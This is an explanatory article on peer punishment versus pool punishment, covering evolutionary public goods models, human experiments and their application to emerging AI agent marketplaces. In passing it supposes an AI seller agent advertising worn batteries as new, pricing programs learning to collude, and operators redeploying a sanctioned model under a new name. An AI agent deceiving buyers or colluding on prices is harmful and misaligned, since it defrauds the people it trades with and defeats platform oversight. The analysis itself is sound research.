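# Central enforcers and peer punishment in economies of AI agents

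## What are peer punishment and pool punishment, and what would they be among AI agents?

Peer punishment and pool punishment are two ways for a group to enforce its rules. Under peer punishment, members use their own resources to sanction an offender after the offence. Under pool punishment, members contribute in advance to a fund or institution that sanctions offenders for them. Researchers developed both ideas to explain how people sustain joint efforts, such as irrigation systems and fisheries, where each member is tempted to take without giving.

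The same problem arises among AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions such as buying, selling or posting to pursue a goal. An agent acts on behalf of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. An agent economy is a setting in which agents of different operators trade, compete or share resources. The platform is the party that hosts their interactions and can admit, restrict or remove agents.

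### One dishonest seller

*Hagglebee* (Lane, 2026) describes a classifieds board where AI agents post things for sale, things wanted, services and tickets. Suppose five firms each run an agent that sells refurbished laptops on such a board, and one agent advertises worn batteries as new. Buyers cannot easily tell the five agents apart before they buy, so after a few bad purchases they trust the whole board less, and the four honest firms lose sales too.

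Several parties could do something about it, each with a different drawback. A rival's agent could check the listing and post a warning, but this takes computing time and may provoke a false warning in return. A buyer's agent could refuse to deal with the seller, but it would lose any bargains the seller still offers. The platform could remove the seller's agent, but it would have to pay for staff or software to examine complaints, and it would lose the seller's fees. It could also have required every seller to deposit a bond at the start, which the seller would forfeit for breaking a rule, but this would tie up honest firms' money too.

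### The public goods game

Researchers study this kind of situation with the public goods game. *Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010) describes it formally. Each of N players can pay an amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r, greater than 1, and divides it equally among all N players, whether they paid or not. If n players contribute, someone who paid nothing earns rcn/N, and a contributor earns rcn/N − c. As long as r is smaller than N, a contributor gets back less from their own contribution than they paid.

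For the five sellers, let c be the $10 that a firm spends on checking that its listings are true, and let r be 3, because honest listings draw buyers from whom all five profit. If all five pay, the $50 becomes $150, and each firm receives $30, a gain of $20. If one firm stops paying, $40 becomes $120 and each firm receives $24. The four that paid gain $14 each, while the fifth gains $24. The fifth is $4 better off than if it had paid, because its own $10 would have returned only $6 to it. Every firm has the same incentive to stop paying, but if all of them stop, none gains anything.

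Sigmund and colleagues mostly use a variant in which each contribution goes only to the other players. A firm is then more tempted to stop paying, because it saves the full $10 whatever the size of the group. The dilemma holds for any r above 1.

A player who takes a share of the common good without contributing is called a free rider, or a defector in the models. Suppose that after the round one honest firm spends $2 to impose a $6 fine on the free rider (the amounts are only for illustration). The free rider drops from $24 to $18, less than the $20 it would have earned by paying, so free riding is no longer worthwhile. The firm that punished ends with $12, and the other three honest firms with $14 each. If the fine makes the free rider contribute in the next round, all five firms earn $20 in that round, including the three that spent nothing on the fine. Those three are second-order free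 riders, because they contribute to the common good but leave the cost of punishing to others.

Punishment is therefore a public good itself, because the whole group benefits but only the punisher pays. If a firm expects another round on the board and is certain that nobody else will punish, it gains by spending $2, because it gets $6 back. It gains more if another firm punishes instead, and the other firms can make the same calculation. In a group that will never meet again, the punisher gets nothing back for its $2.

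Under pool punishment, firms pay for sanctions in advance. Suppose each firm pays $1 into a sanctioning fund before the round starts. If everyone then behaves, each firm ends with $19, whereas under peer punishment each would keep $20 because there would be no one to punish. But paying in advance shows who supports punishment. As Sigmund and colleagues point out, when everyone behaves, nobody can tell a peer punisher from a firm that would never punish. A firm that doesn't pay into the fund is visible at once, and the others can fine it too. Fining those who don't help pay for punishment is called second-order punishment.

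### Two meanings of "central"

Sigmund and colleagues illustrate pool punishment with settlers who pay a sheriff to keep order. This arrangement combines two changes: the settlers now pay for punishment through a common fund, and a designated enforcer decides whom to punish. A designated enforcer is a person, institution or AI agent with the power to sanction others.

A group can have a punishment fund without appointing anyone to decide whom to punish. In Toshio Yamagishi's public goods experiment, the first to include punishment, players paid into a punishment pool before the main game. A fixed rule fined those who contributed least, and the size of the pool set the fine. A group could also give one member the power to punish and have that member pay for it personally, with no shared fund.

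Studies of people often compare peer punishment with an arrangement that changes how punishment is funded, who decides on it, and usually when people pay. If the group does better under the second arrangement, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. This matters for the design of agent economies because funding and decision-making fail in different ways. A fund fails when too few traders pay into it, while a well-funded enforcer may still punish the wrong agent or take a bribe.

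### Agent economies in late 2026

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin (designed or unplanned) and by permeability, which is how much the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other. They expected an unplanned and highly permeable economy to emerge by default. Such an economy may have no appointed enforcer, and a dishonest agent in it can harm people outside the market.

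By late 2026, much of the infrastructure for such an economy exists, but there is little verifiable trade. In June, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle payments, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, went live in January. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service.

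The payment figures need similar care. Most of them concern x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of the web request. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base, over 87 percent of them for less than 10 cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21 percent were fictitious, with a wallet paying itself or money circling in a closed loop, and a further 64 percent stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. They could only place the value of independent trade somewhere between about $188,000 and $20.3 million.

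In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) screened x402 payments on three blockchains for likely commerce and found $25.6 million since May 2025. He estimated that AI agents, rather than ordinary scripts, accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that amount, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. These figures cover only public ledgers, so they exclude purchases by shopping assistants that pay through ordinary merchants.

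### Who would punish whom

A bad review is the closest thing to peer punishment in such a market. Under ERC-8004, anyone except an agent's own controllers can post a score for it without proving they ever did business with it. Xiong and colleagues found that building up or ruining a reputation this way cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, looked like coordinated fake identities. With those reviewers' feedback removed, 16 percent of rated agents on Ethereum and 87 percent on Base had no valid feedback left.

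This differs from the theory of peer punishment, which assumes that punishing costs the punisher something. When a report costs a fraction of a cent, the second-order free rider is less of a worry, but a dishonest seller can denounce its honest rivals at the same low cost. Punishment of those who contribute, often by those who do not, is called antisocial punishment.

An agent that refuses to deal gives up a trade, so refusal fits the definition of peer punishment better. Refusal also depends on information. *Diagon* (2026) describes a research market where language-model agents may not carry out their own tasks and must buy work from each other. Before bidding on a task, an agent sees the reputation of whoever posted it. Whole groups can refuse as well. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, notes that retailers may not want shopping agents on their sites at all. A blanket ban excludes honest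 and dishonest agents alike, so it is more an entry rule than a punishment.

A platform that removes offenders and covers the cost from the fees of all its sellers is like the settlers' sheriff. It is central in both senses, since a designated party decides on punishment and a common fund pays for it. Escrow has a designated decision-maker but no common fund for punishment. Under ERC-8183, a proposed standard for hiring agents, a client deposits the payment for a task, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. The evaluator may also be an AI agent, since *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists evaluator among the roles that agents can take in service markets, along with provider, requester and broker.

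Bonds resemble pool punishment in that everyone pays beforehand, but honest traders get their money back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how large a bond would have to be. An agent handles a volume v of other people's money, earns a fee f on each dollar, and could instead run off with a share θ. The bond is a share k of the volume, and coming back under a new name costs R. If we ignore the costs of providing good service and tying up the deposit, cheating pays more than honest work in a single period when (θ − f − k)v exceeds R.

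Suppose the agent handles $1,000, could steal half of it, earns 5 percent for honest work, and can return under a new name for $50. Without a bond, stealing nets $450 and honest work $50, so a $400 bond would make the two equal. This comparison covers only one period. An agent with a good reputation would also lose later business by stealing, but its reputation attracts more money for it to steal. Larger bonds also make honest trading less profitable.

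### What an agent can lose, and who bears it

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists sanctions for agents that collude, but they would also work for other offences. It distinguishes penalties on an agent's reward or score, limits on its capabilities, and limits on its participation. Forfeited money belongs on the list too.

| Sanction | Forms it can take | Who bears it |
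|---|---|---|
| Score penalty | Negative reward in training; lower trust score and fewer valuable deals | The agent, if it learns from the reward; otherwise the operator, through lost business |
| Loss of tools or permissions | No access to certain tools, shared memory or communication channels | The agent can do less; the operator loses the service |
| Exclusion | Restricted trading partners, a temporary ban, a permanent ban | The operator, unless it can re-enter under a new identity |
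| Loss of money | Fine, forfeited bond, withheld payment | The operator |

Only the negative reward acts on the agent directly. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. Chica and colleagues added a penalty for pricing above the market average to the learning rule, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. A language model in commercial use generally does not learn this way from one sale to the next. A lower score therefore changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent or its operator reads the score and reacts.

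A fine is the clearest case of a loss that falls on the operator. Grigera Naón describes developers loading an agent's wallet with digital dollars, which the agent spends without asking anyone to approve each purchase. A fine on such an agent takes the developer's money, and the agent loses at most the means to finish its task.

The operator may also escape punishment. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who very slightly alters a sanctioned "Model A" and redeploys it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. They also warn that sanctions could punish organisations for behaviour that emerged among the agents and that nobody programmed. Both problems concern the link between an agent and whoever is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" registry with verifiable statements of each operator's identity, modelled on banks' checks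 on their customers. Hodge notes that declaring ownership is voluntary on the existing public registries and that most participants do not do it.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the sanction. Deterrence discourages an offence through the prospect of a later sanction, so it needs an agent or operator who takes that prospect into account beforehand. Sanctions may fail to deter AI agents. Containment restricts an agent to limit the harm it can do, whether or not its conduct changes. For example, Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic protocols to freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction. Prevention blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, as when the board checks the battery claim and rejects the listing before any buyer sees it.

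## When does each kind of punishment survive in evolutionary models?

In an evolutionary model of punishment, players copy whoever earns more and don't need to care about the group. Researchers then work out which strategies spread. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) put peer and pool punishment into one such model. They found that either kind can take hold if players are free to opt out of the game. When the two compete, which one wins depends on whether pool punishers also fine players who don't pay into the punishment fund.

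### Five strategies and a rule for copying

The model has a population of M players. Again and again, a random group of N of them gets the chance to play the public goods game, in the variant where each contribution goes only to the other players. Every player follows one of five strategies:

- A contributor pays c into the common pot and never punishes anyone.
- A free rider joins the game and pays nothing.
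- An abstainer stays out and earns a fixed amount σ from some other activity.
- A pool punisher pays c and, before the game, also pays a fee G into a punishment fund.
- A peer punisher pays c and, after the game, fines each free rider in the group β, at a cost of γ per fine.

Each pool punisher in a group pays into the fund and adds B to the fine on every free rider. If only one member of a group wants to play, there is no game and that player also earns σ.

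Players change strategy in two ways. Usually, player i compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player j and copies j with probability 1/(1 + exp[−s(Pj − Pi)]), where Pi and Pj are their average payoffs and s is the strength of imitation. If s is zero, this probability is 1/2 whatever the payoffs. If s is very large, players always copy someone who earns more and never copy someone who earns less. Occasionally, with probability μ, a player instead switches to a random strategy, which Sigmund and colleagues call exploration.

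The model can be solved exactly when imitation is strong and exploration is very rare. An explorer's new strategy then either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next exploration, so the population nearly always uses a single strategy. The share of time it spends on each strategy can be calculated from just the probabilities that a lone newcomer's strategy will take over each kind of population.

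### What each player earns

Sigmund and colleagues illustrate the model with groups of five, r = 3 and c = 1. An abstainer earns 1. The fund's fee, the fine per fund member, the peer punisher's fine and the cost of imposing it are all 0.7. When five contributors play, each pays 1 and receives 3 from the other four, for a net gain of 2.

Now let four punishers of the same kind meet a fifth player. That player's payoff depends on its own strategy:

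| The fifth player | With four pool punishers | With four peer punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes like the others | 1.3 | 2 |
| Contributes only, no second-order punishment | 2 | 2 |
| Contributes only, second-order punishment | −0.8 | 2, since nobody notices |
| Free rides | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of punisher can keep out a free rider, who collects 3 but has only 0.2 left after four fines of 0.7. They fare differently against a contributor who leaves the punishing to others. Among pool punishers, that contributor avoids the fee and earns 2 instead of 1.3, so other players copy it and the fund runs out of money. If the pool punishers fine it like a free rider, it loses 2.8 and ends with −0.8, which is worse than the free rider's 0.2 because it also paid the contribution.

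When all peer punishers contribute, each earns 2 because there is nobody to fine. A contributor who would never punish also earns 2. Since players with equal payoffs copy each other at random, non-punishers can replace the punishers by chance, and a free rider who then enters goes unfined. Second-order punishment, which targets those who fail to punish, does not prevent this because non-punishers cannot be identified until someone free rides.

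### How long each strategy lasts

Without punishers, the population cycles from contributors to free riders to abstainers and back. Free riders replace contributors because they save the contribution. When everyone free rides, each player earns 0, so abstainers, who earn 1, take over. Once everyone abstains, the first new contributor has no partner and also earns 1. The next change is equally likely to remove that player or add a second contributor. Once there are two, contributors earn more than abstainers and spread.

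Punishers can enter at the same point, when everyone abstains. They then stay for as long as nothing displaces them. For M = 100, the formulas of Sigmund and colleagues give these long-run shares of time, in percent:

| Punishers in the model | Contributors | Free riders | Abstainers | Pool punishers | Peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | – | – |
| Pool, no second-order punishment | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 14.3 | – |
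| Pool, second-order punishment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Peer, with or without second-order punishment | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | – | 94.4 |
| Both, no second-order punishment | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Both, second-order punishment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Peer punishers have a high share because drift is slow. In the version with contributors, free riders, abstainers and peer punishers, an explorer in a population of M peer punishers becomes a contributor one time in three, and a contributor who earns the same as everyone else has a 1 in M chance of eventually taking over. A population of 100 peer punishers therefore lasts for about 300 explorations on average, while a population of contributors, free riders or abstainers lasts for about three. Drift is faster in small populations, and by the same formula a population of ten consists of peer punishers 67 percent of the time.

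When both kinds of punisher compete and second-order punishment is available, pool punishers also fine peer punishers, who do not pay into the fund. Peer punishers do not fine pool punishers in return, but Sigmund and colleagues stress that this assumption does not affect the outcome, because everyone contributes in a population of only punishers and peer punishers have no one to fine. Drift eventually ends the peer punishers' dominance, the usual cycle follows, and at some point the pool punishers take over. After that, no single newcomer can earn as much as they do.

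The 100 percent figure applies to the limit of very rare exploration. In simulations with more frequent exploration, where about one update in a hundred was random, cooperation among peer punishers collapsed and abstainers prevailed. Pool punishers with second-order punishment withstood much higher rates of exploration.

### What the stability costs

Sigmund and colleagues write that choosing pool punishment over peer punishment means efficiency is "traded for stability". Pool punishers pay the fee even when there is nobody to punish, so each earns 1.3, while a peer punisher earns 2.

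This may not be a good trade. If we weight each strategy's payoff by its share of time in the contest without second-order punishment, the average player earns about 1.95, even including the periods when cooperation has collapsed. The stable fund yields 1.3, a third less. So when players rarely explore, they lose much less to occasional breakdowns than to maintaining a permanent fund. The fund is worthwhile when players explore so often that peer punishment could not survive, or when a single breakdown does damage that the payoffs leave out.

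The size of the loss also depends on whether the fund's total cost grows with the number of punishers. In this model every pool punisher pays the full 0.7, so a group of five spends 3.5 on enforcement, even if a single payment would cover adequate enforcement. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a variant in which a fund costs 0.7 in total and those who pay share the bill. With second-order punishment, everyone pays and each player earns 1.86, which removes most of the inefficiency. Whether pool punishment is expensive in practice therefore depends largely on how much of its cost is fixed, which evolutionary theory does not settle.

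### Why both kinds fail when nobody can stay out

If the game is compulsory, the cycle loses the step that lets punishers in. In a population of free riders, a lone contributor pays 1 and gets nothing back, and a lone pool punisher ends with −1.7. A lone peer punisher does worst, with −3.8, because it pays for four fines as well as its contribution. Other players therefore don't copy any of the three. In a large population with the values above, pool punishers earn more than free riders only once they make up about 61 percent of players. Peer punishers need about 68 percent.

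Abstainers remove this barrier. They displace the free riders, and punishers can easily enter a population of abstainers because a lone punisher earns 1, the same as everyone else, and two punishers who meet earn 1.3 each if they run a fund, or 2 each if they are peer punishers. The outside activity must yield more than 0, or no free rider would switch to it, but less than punishers earn together. With σ = 1, a fund with a fee of 1 or more could not get started.

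An existing fund is easier to sustain than a new one. Sigmund and colleagues note that a compulsory game with second-order punishment has two stable states, universal free riding and universal pool punishment, so a fund that already covers everyone can withstand single deviants. In their simulations, free riding still prevailed in the long run because a population that fell into it almost never got out.

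Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that relying on voluntary participation limits the model. A fishing village can send some people to work on farms instead, but nobody can opt out of the climate or a war.

### The infinite regress

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed second-order punishment in 1992 as a remedy for players who leave punishing to others. But if players must punish those who do not punish, someone must also punish those who neglect this duty, and so on without end. Sigmund and colleagues explain that this chain is weak at the far end because occasions for fourth-order or fifth-order punishment hardly ever arise. Players who would shirk it therefore lose nothing and can spread by drift. This leaves the level below without support, until the whole structure collapses.

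A fund shortens the chain because payment is a single visible act. Anyone who has paid has done their part in punishing both free riders and non-payers, and has no further duty. This part of the argument is persuasive, but Sigmund and colleagues assume it from the start, since their pool punishers automatically fine every non-payer. They also leave open how players set up a fund and, in their words, "who guards the guardians", and their model doesn't allow enforcers to take bribes.

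*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that players who punish every departure from a rule, including the failure to punish, can keep a useless or harmful rule in place as firmly as a good one. If players don't punish those who fail to punish, punishment stays limited. *Why people punish defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) recounts the 1992 article's finding that when a punisher's private gains exceed the cost of punishing, punishment may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency.

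### Punishing by refusing help

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) avoids the regress by making punishment profitable. In its model, players first decide whether to give up C to contribute to a joint project. Then, in each of a long series of rounds, one random member of the group needs help, and each of the others can give up c to provide a benefit b. A "Shunner" contributes to the project and helps only those in good standing. Players who did not contribute lose their good standing for life.

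A Shunner who refuses to help a free rider saves resources and keeps its own reputation, since everyone accepts the refusal as justified. A softer player, who helps everybody, uses more resources and gets nothing extra for it. Mistakes therefore make the system stronger. Players who fail to help by accident fall temporarily into bad standing, which regularly gives Shunners a chance to save resources that softer players use.

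The threat of shunning works if the mutual aid is worth more than the contribution. With one set of values from the article (groups of 100, b = 2, c = 1, twenty rounds on average, and one failure to help in twenty), the aid is worth about 18 to a player in good standing, and the contribution is 5. This condition does not depend on the benefit of the joint project, so shunning can also sustain projects that return less than players put in, which is the same "or anything else" problem.

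Panchanathan and Boyd make the demanding assumption that every member of a group knows every other member's full history, and they leave out errors of perception, where two players disagree about who did what. Shunners also struggle to spread when they are rare. If a few Shunners arrive in a population that practises mutual aid but ignores the joint project, they refuse to help nearly everyone, because almost no one has contributed. The others see these refusals as unjustified and stop helping the Shunners, who lose most of the value of mutual aid.

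In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model contains no players who take help without giving it, and showed in a simplified version that cooperation breaks down once such players enter. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply. Under the model's own rules, a player who refuses to help someone in good standing also loses good standing, so Fowler's objection seems most serious where reputations don't reflect such refusals.

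### Punishing only in sufficient numbers

Real people seldom take on a whole group of offenders alone, as the peer punisher who ends with −3.8 does. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first check how many others are willing to punish. At the start, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal that it is willing. It acts only if at least τ others have signalled, and otherwise it neither contributes nor punishes. A rare punisher therefore loses only the payoff it gave up to signal.

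They also assume that punishers lose less in total when more of them act together. In their main example, each of n punishers loses k/n², so four punishers lose a sixteenth of k each and a quarter of k in total. When they removed this advantage and kept the total loss constant, punishment became stable only at much higher frequencies of punishers.

This arrangement survives second-order free riders. If a punisher stopped punishing in a group with exactly enough punishers, punishment and cooperation would end, and it would lose more than it saved. In groups with more punishers than necessary, those who don't punish do better. These two effects balance, and the population settles at a mixture of punishers and others who contribute under threat of punishment. In the article's groups of 18, a quorum of four punishers achieves about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could achieve.

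A population without punishers needs extra help to reach this mixture. When groups form at random, such a population is stable whenever a lone punisher would hold back. Boyd and colleagues therefore assume that group members are slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Rare punishers with a low threshold can then spread if cooperation produces enough benefit (four times what the cooperator gives up, but not twice). The signal must also lower the sender's payoff enough to deter liars, who would otherwise announce that they will punish, prompt others to do so, and then not take part.

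### A fund that everyone can see

In the 2010 model, free riders free ride whether or not the group has a fund, until they copy someone else. The main change Schoenmakers and colleagues made was to let players react to the threat of a fine, by telling them whether a fund exists before they decide to contribute. Some of these players are opportunists, who never pay into the fund and contribute to the common pot only if a fund exists. The fine in the 2010 model also grows with the number of players who pay into the fund, whereas in the newer model a single payment is enough to set up a fund that fines every free rider 1.5.

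This makes it much easier for punishers to enter. Where there is no fund, opportunists behave exactly like free riders, so their numbers can grow by drift. When a player then pays 0.7 for a fund in a group with four opportunists, all four contribute, and the payer earns 1.3 instead of nothing. Pool punishment can therefore arise when the game is compulsory and there is no second-order punishment.

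This strategy does not spread to everyone, because it earns 1.3, while an opportunist in a group with a fund earns 2. An opportunist earns 0 if the other four players are also opportunists, which happens with probability x⁴ in a large population where x is the share of opportunists. The two strategies earn the same when 2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3, which gives x ≈ 0.77. About 77 percent of players never pay for enforcement, yet 73 percent of groups cooperate fully. The average payoff is 1.3, the same as in a population where everyone pays into a fund.

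The result depends on whether players know a fund exists and whether one member's payment is enough to deter free riding. Opportunists who do not know of a fund free ride and get fined, and the mixture became stable only when roughly three quarters of the players knew whether a fund existed. Schoenmakers and colleagues also tested weaker funds, where several members have to pay before the fine deters anyone. Stable funds still evolved, but only for some parameter values. In the compulsory version, the outcome then also depended on the starting point, so the earlier barrier partly returned.

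### Neighbours instead of strangers

All the models so far mix players at random, apart from the slight relatedness in Boyd and colleagues' groups. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, placed the players on a square grid. Each player forms a group with its four nearest neighbours, also joins the groups centred on them, and copies only neighbours. Players cannot opt out of the game, and there is no second-order punishment. Under these conditions, pool punishment would die out in a well-mixed population.

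On the grid, pool punishers survive by forming compact clusters. Inside a cluster they benefit from one another's contributions, and at its edge they fine the free riders. With r = 2 and a very small fee of 0.01, raising the fine first let the pool punishers coexist with free riders and then let them take over the whole grid. A still higher fine weakened the free riders so much that plain contributors could survive, and contributors displace pool punishers because they don't pay the fee. The three strategies then kept displacing one another across the grid indefinitely, and further increases in the fine reduced the share of pool punishers.

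In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) added peer punishers to the grid. When each peer fine cost the punisher as much as a pool punisher paid into the fund, pool punishers died out and peer punishers prevailed over a wide range of parameter values. Pool punishers survived only when peer fines were small and cost the punisher little. For some parameter values, the two kinds of punishment cancelled each other out and the free riders won.

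Peer punishment could also cause its own failure when fines were expensive to impose. Where peer punishers border free riders, the fines lower both sides' payoffs, so players there switch to contributing without punishing and form a thin layer between the two groups. Free riders can advance through this layer, and once no punishers are left, they displace the contributors too. With r = 2 and a cost of 0.8 per fine, peer punishers on their own could push back free riders with a fine of about 1, but with contributors present they needed a fine more than twice as large to take over the grid.

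The grid model requires repeated contact with the same neighbours and learning from them, rather than an option to exit. It also lacks the 2010 model's clear ranking, since small changes in the fine or its cost can reverse the result.

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) relaxes another common assumption, that the multiplier r is fixed. In its games, the return on contributions varies with the mix of strategies in the group, including peer punishment. This suits a classifieds board, where the tenth honest seller may increase buyers' trust more than the second.

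### When contributors are the ones who get punished

In each of these models, punishers target only players who have failed to contribute or to punish. In experiments, people also fine contributors, and Sigmund and colleagues say that their model excludes such antisocial punishment. The omission is serious because, in earlier models that allow every kind of punishment, antisocial punishment can become common and punishment can stop helping cooperation altogether. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews these models.

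Most of the antisocial punishers in the voluntary game are abstainers, who stay out of the project and then sanction those who take part. This stops contributors from spreading among abstainers, which is how cooperation restarts. Suppose two contributors find each other in a population of abstainers and earn 2 each. If the three abstainers in their group each fine each contributor 0.7, the contributors end up with −0.1, less than the 1 that an undisturbed abstainer earns. While contributors are rare, most abstainers never meet one, so the average abstainer spends almost nothing on imposing fines.

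The 2025 model applies this idea to politics. It centres on a public that does not defend institutions against those who disrupt them, which makes it a second-order free rider. The public also penalises anyone who does defend them, so defenders bear both the burden of enforcement and a penalty for it.

One possible solution is to prevent abstainers and participants from punishing each other. Schoenmakers and colleagues credit Julián García and Arne Traulsen with showing that the problem can disappear if those who stay out of the game cannot be punished. Sigmund and colleagues suggest that funds are less open to this abuse because players who vote on the rules beforehand rarely allow fines on contributors, but this is an observation about people and does not follow from the model.

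### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The assumption that successful strategies get copied holds only partly, because operators usually have to do the copying, not the agents themselves. Operators can give their agent a rival's successful strategy if they know about it, but they seldom see a rival's profits. Public ledgers show payments, but Ling and colleagues found that much of that traffic is wallets paying themselves or their associates.

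An update to a popular model could also change the behavior of every agent built on it on the same day, whereas Sigmund and colleagues solved the case in which one agent deviates at a time. Such an update could raise the share of pool punishers above the 61 percent they need in a compulsory game, or it could just as easily remove most of the punishers.

Peer punishment looks weaker among agents than in the model, because the model leaves out the effort of looking for offenders. An agent that polices a board must spend computing time checking its rivals' listings even if all of them turn out to be true. If this lowers its payoff by 0.01 per round, peer punishers earn 1.99 and contributors 2. Under strong imitation, contributors then take over every time they appear, instead of 1 time in 100. In the version without a fund, the peer punishers' share of time falls from 94 percent to 14 percent,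 the same as for a fund without second-order punishment. Noisier copying would make this drop smaller, but the 94 percent share does depend on peer punishers earning exactly as much as contributors when there is no one to punish.

Whether participants can leave depends on the market. A firm that dislikes a classifieds board can sell its laptops elsewhere, so the voluntary game fits. That game does not fit when many agents' requests use up a website's capacity, because the site's other users cannot avoid the harm. A model with a visible punishment fund and opportunists fits that case better. The fund must be publicly known, which would be easier to achieve with software agents than with people if operators build them to check for a fund before each transaction.

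Of the models' assumptions, the one that agents meet most easily is that contributions are visible, at least when the contributions are money, because a ledger can record who has paid into a fund. A platform can also make the fee a condition of entry, which leaves no second-order free riders to fine. In an unplanned economy with no platform in charge, nobody can impose that condition, so the traders face the problem that these models describe.

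Past conduct is much harder to see than payments. Shunning requires everyone to know and agree on who behaved badly, but most reviewers on the public registries that Xiong and colleagues studied looked like coordinated fakes. A player who fails to contribute in Panchanathan and Boyd's model stays in bad standing for life, whereas an operator may be able to clear an agent's bad standing by registering it again under a new name.

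## Which kind of punishment do people choose, and which works better?

In experiments, people maintain a punishment fund if it also fines those who don't pay into it, as the evolutionary models predict. Whether they do better with the fund than with peer punishment depends mostly on its cost. When a fund used up a quarter or more of what a group could gain by cooperating, the group generally did at least as well with peer punishment. Students mostly avoided a strict authority when each chose alone, but voted for one when the result bound the whole group.

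### The first experiments

Without punishment, players in public goods experiments contribute about half of their money in the first round and less as the game goes on. *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) puts the typical average over ten rounds at around a quarter.

*State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) reports that in Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, each unit paid into a punishment fund took two units from whoever contributed least to the common pot, and contributions rose. The players had no other kind of punishment, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would choose a fund.

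Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied peer punishment in experiments published in 2000 and 2002. Many players paid to punish even when they could gain nothing from it, and they fined free riders more heavily the less those players contributed compared with cooperators. Contributions went up, but fines cost both the punisher and the punished, so a group that contributes more can still end up with less money. Markussen and colleagues cite both experiments as examples of this common problem.

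In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between a public goods game with peer punishment (and rewards) and one without. Most started in the game without punishment but switched after a few rounds, apparently because they saw that players in the other game earned more. This account comes from *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), who based their own experiment on the same design. In two other experiments that Kamei and colleagues review, players chose only once, and most rejected peer punishment. People seem to need some experience of free riding before they accept peer punishment.

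### A fund that nobody could afford to leave

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the 2010 model of Sigmund and colleagues with 100 volunteers in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join the game and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among the participants, so if all five contributed, each gained €1.05. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to take €1 from a free rider. A player could instead pay €0.50 into a fund called "police", and each payment raised every free rider's fine by €1.

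Six groups could use only peer punishment, six could use only the fund, and eight could use both. After two practice games, each group played 25 rounds. From the eleventh round on, second-order punishment also applied, with the same fine as for free riding.

In the groups with only peer punishment, this change made no significant difference. In the groups with only the fund, few players had paid into it during the first ten rounds. Once the fund also fined non-payers, most players paid and free riding fell, but average earnings dropped by about a third. The same happened where both kinds of punishment were available. In the last ten rounds, the majority of a group paid into the fund 87.5 percent of the time, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

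In the groups that could use both kinds of punishment, players used the fund slightly more than peer punishment even before second-order punishment began. This went against the model, in which peer punishers do better at that stage. The difference was small, and a low count of peer fines may only mean that few players were free riding.

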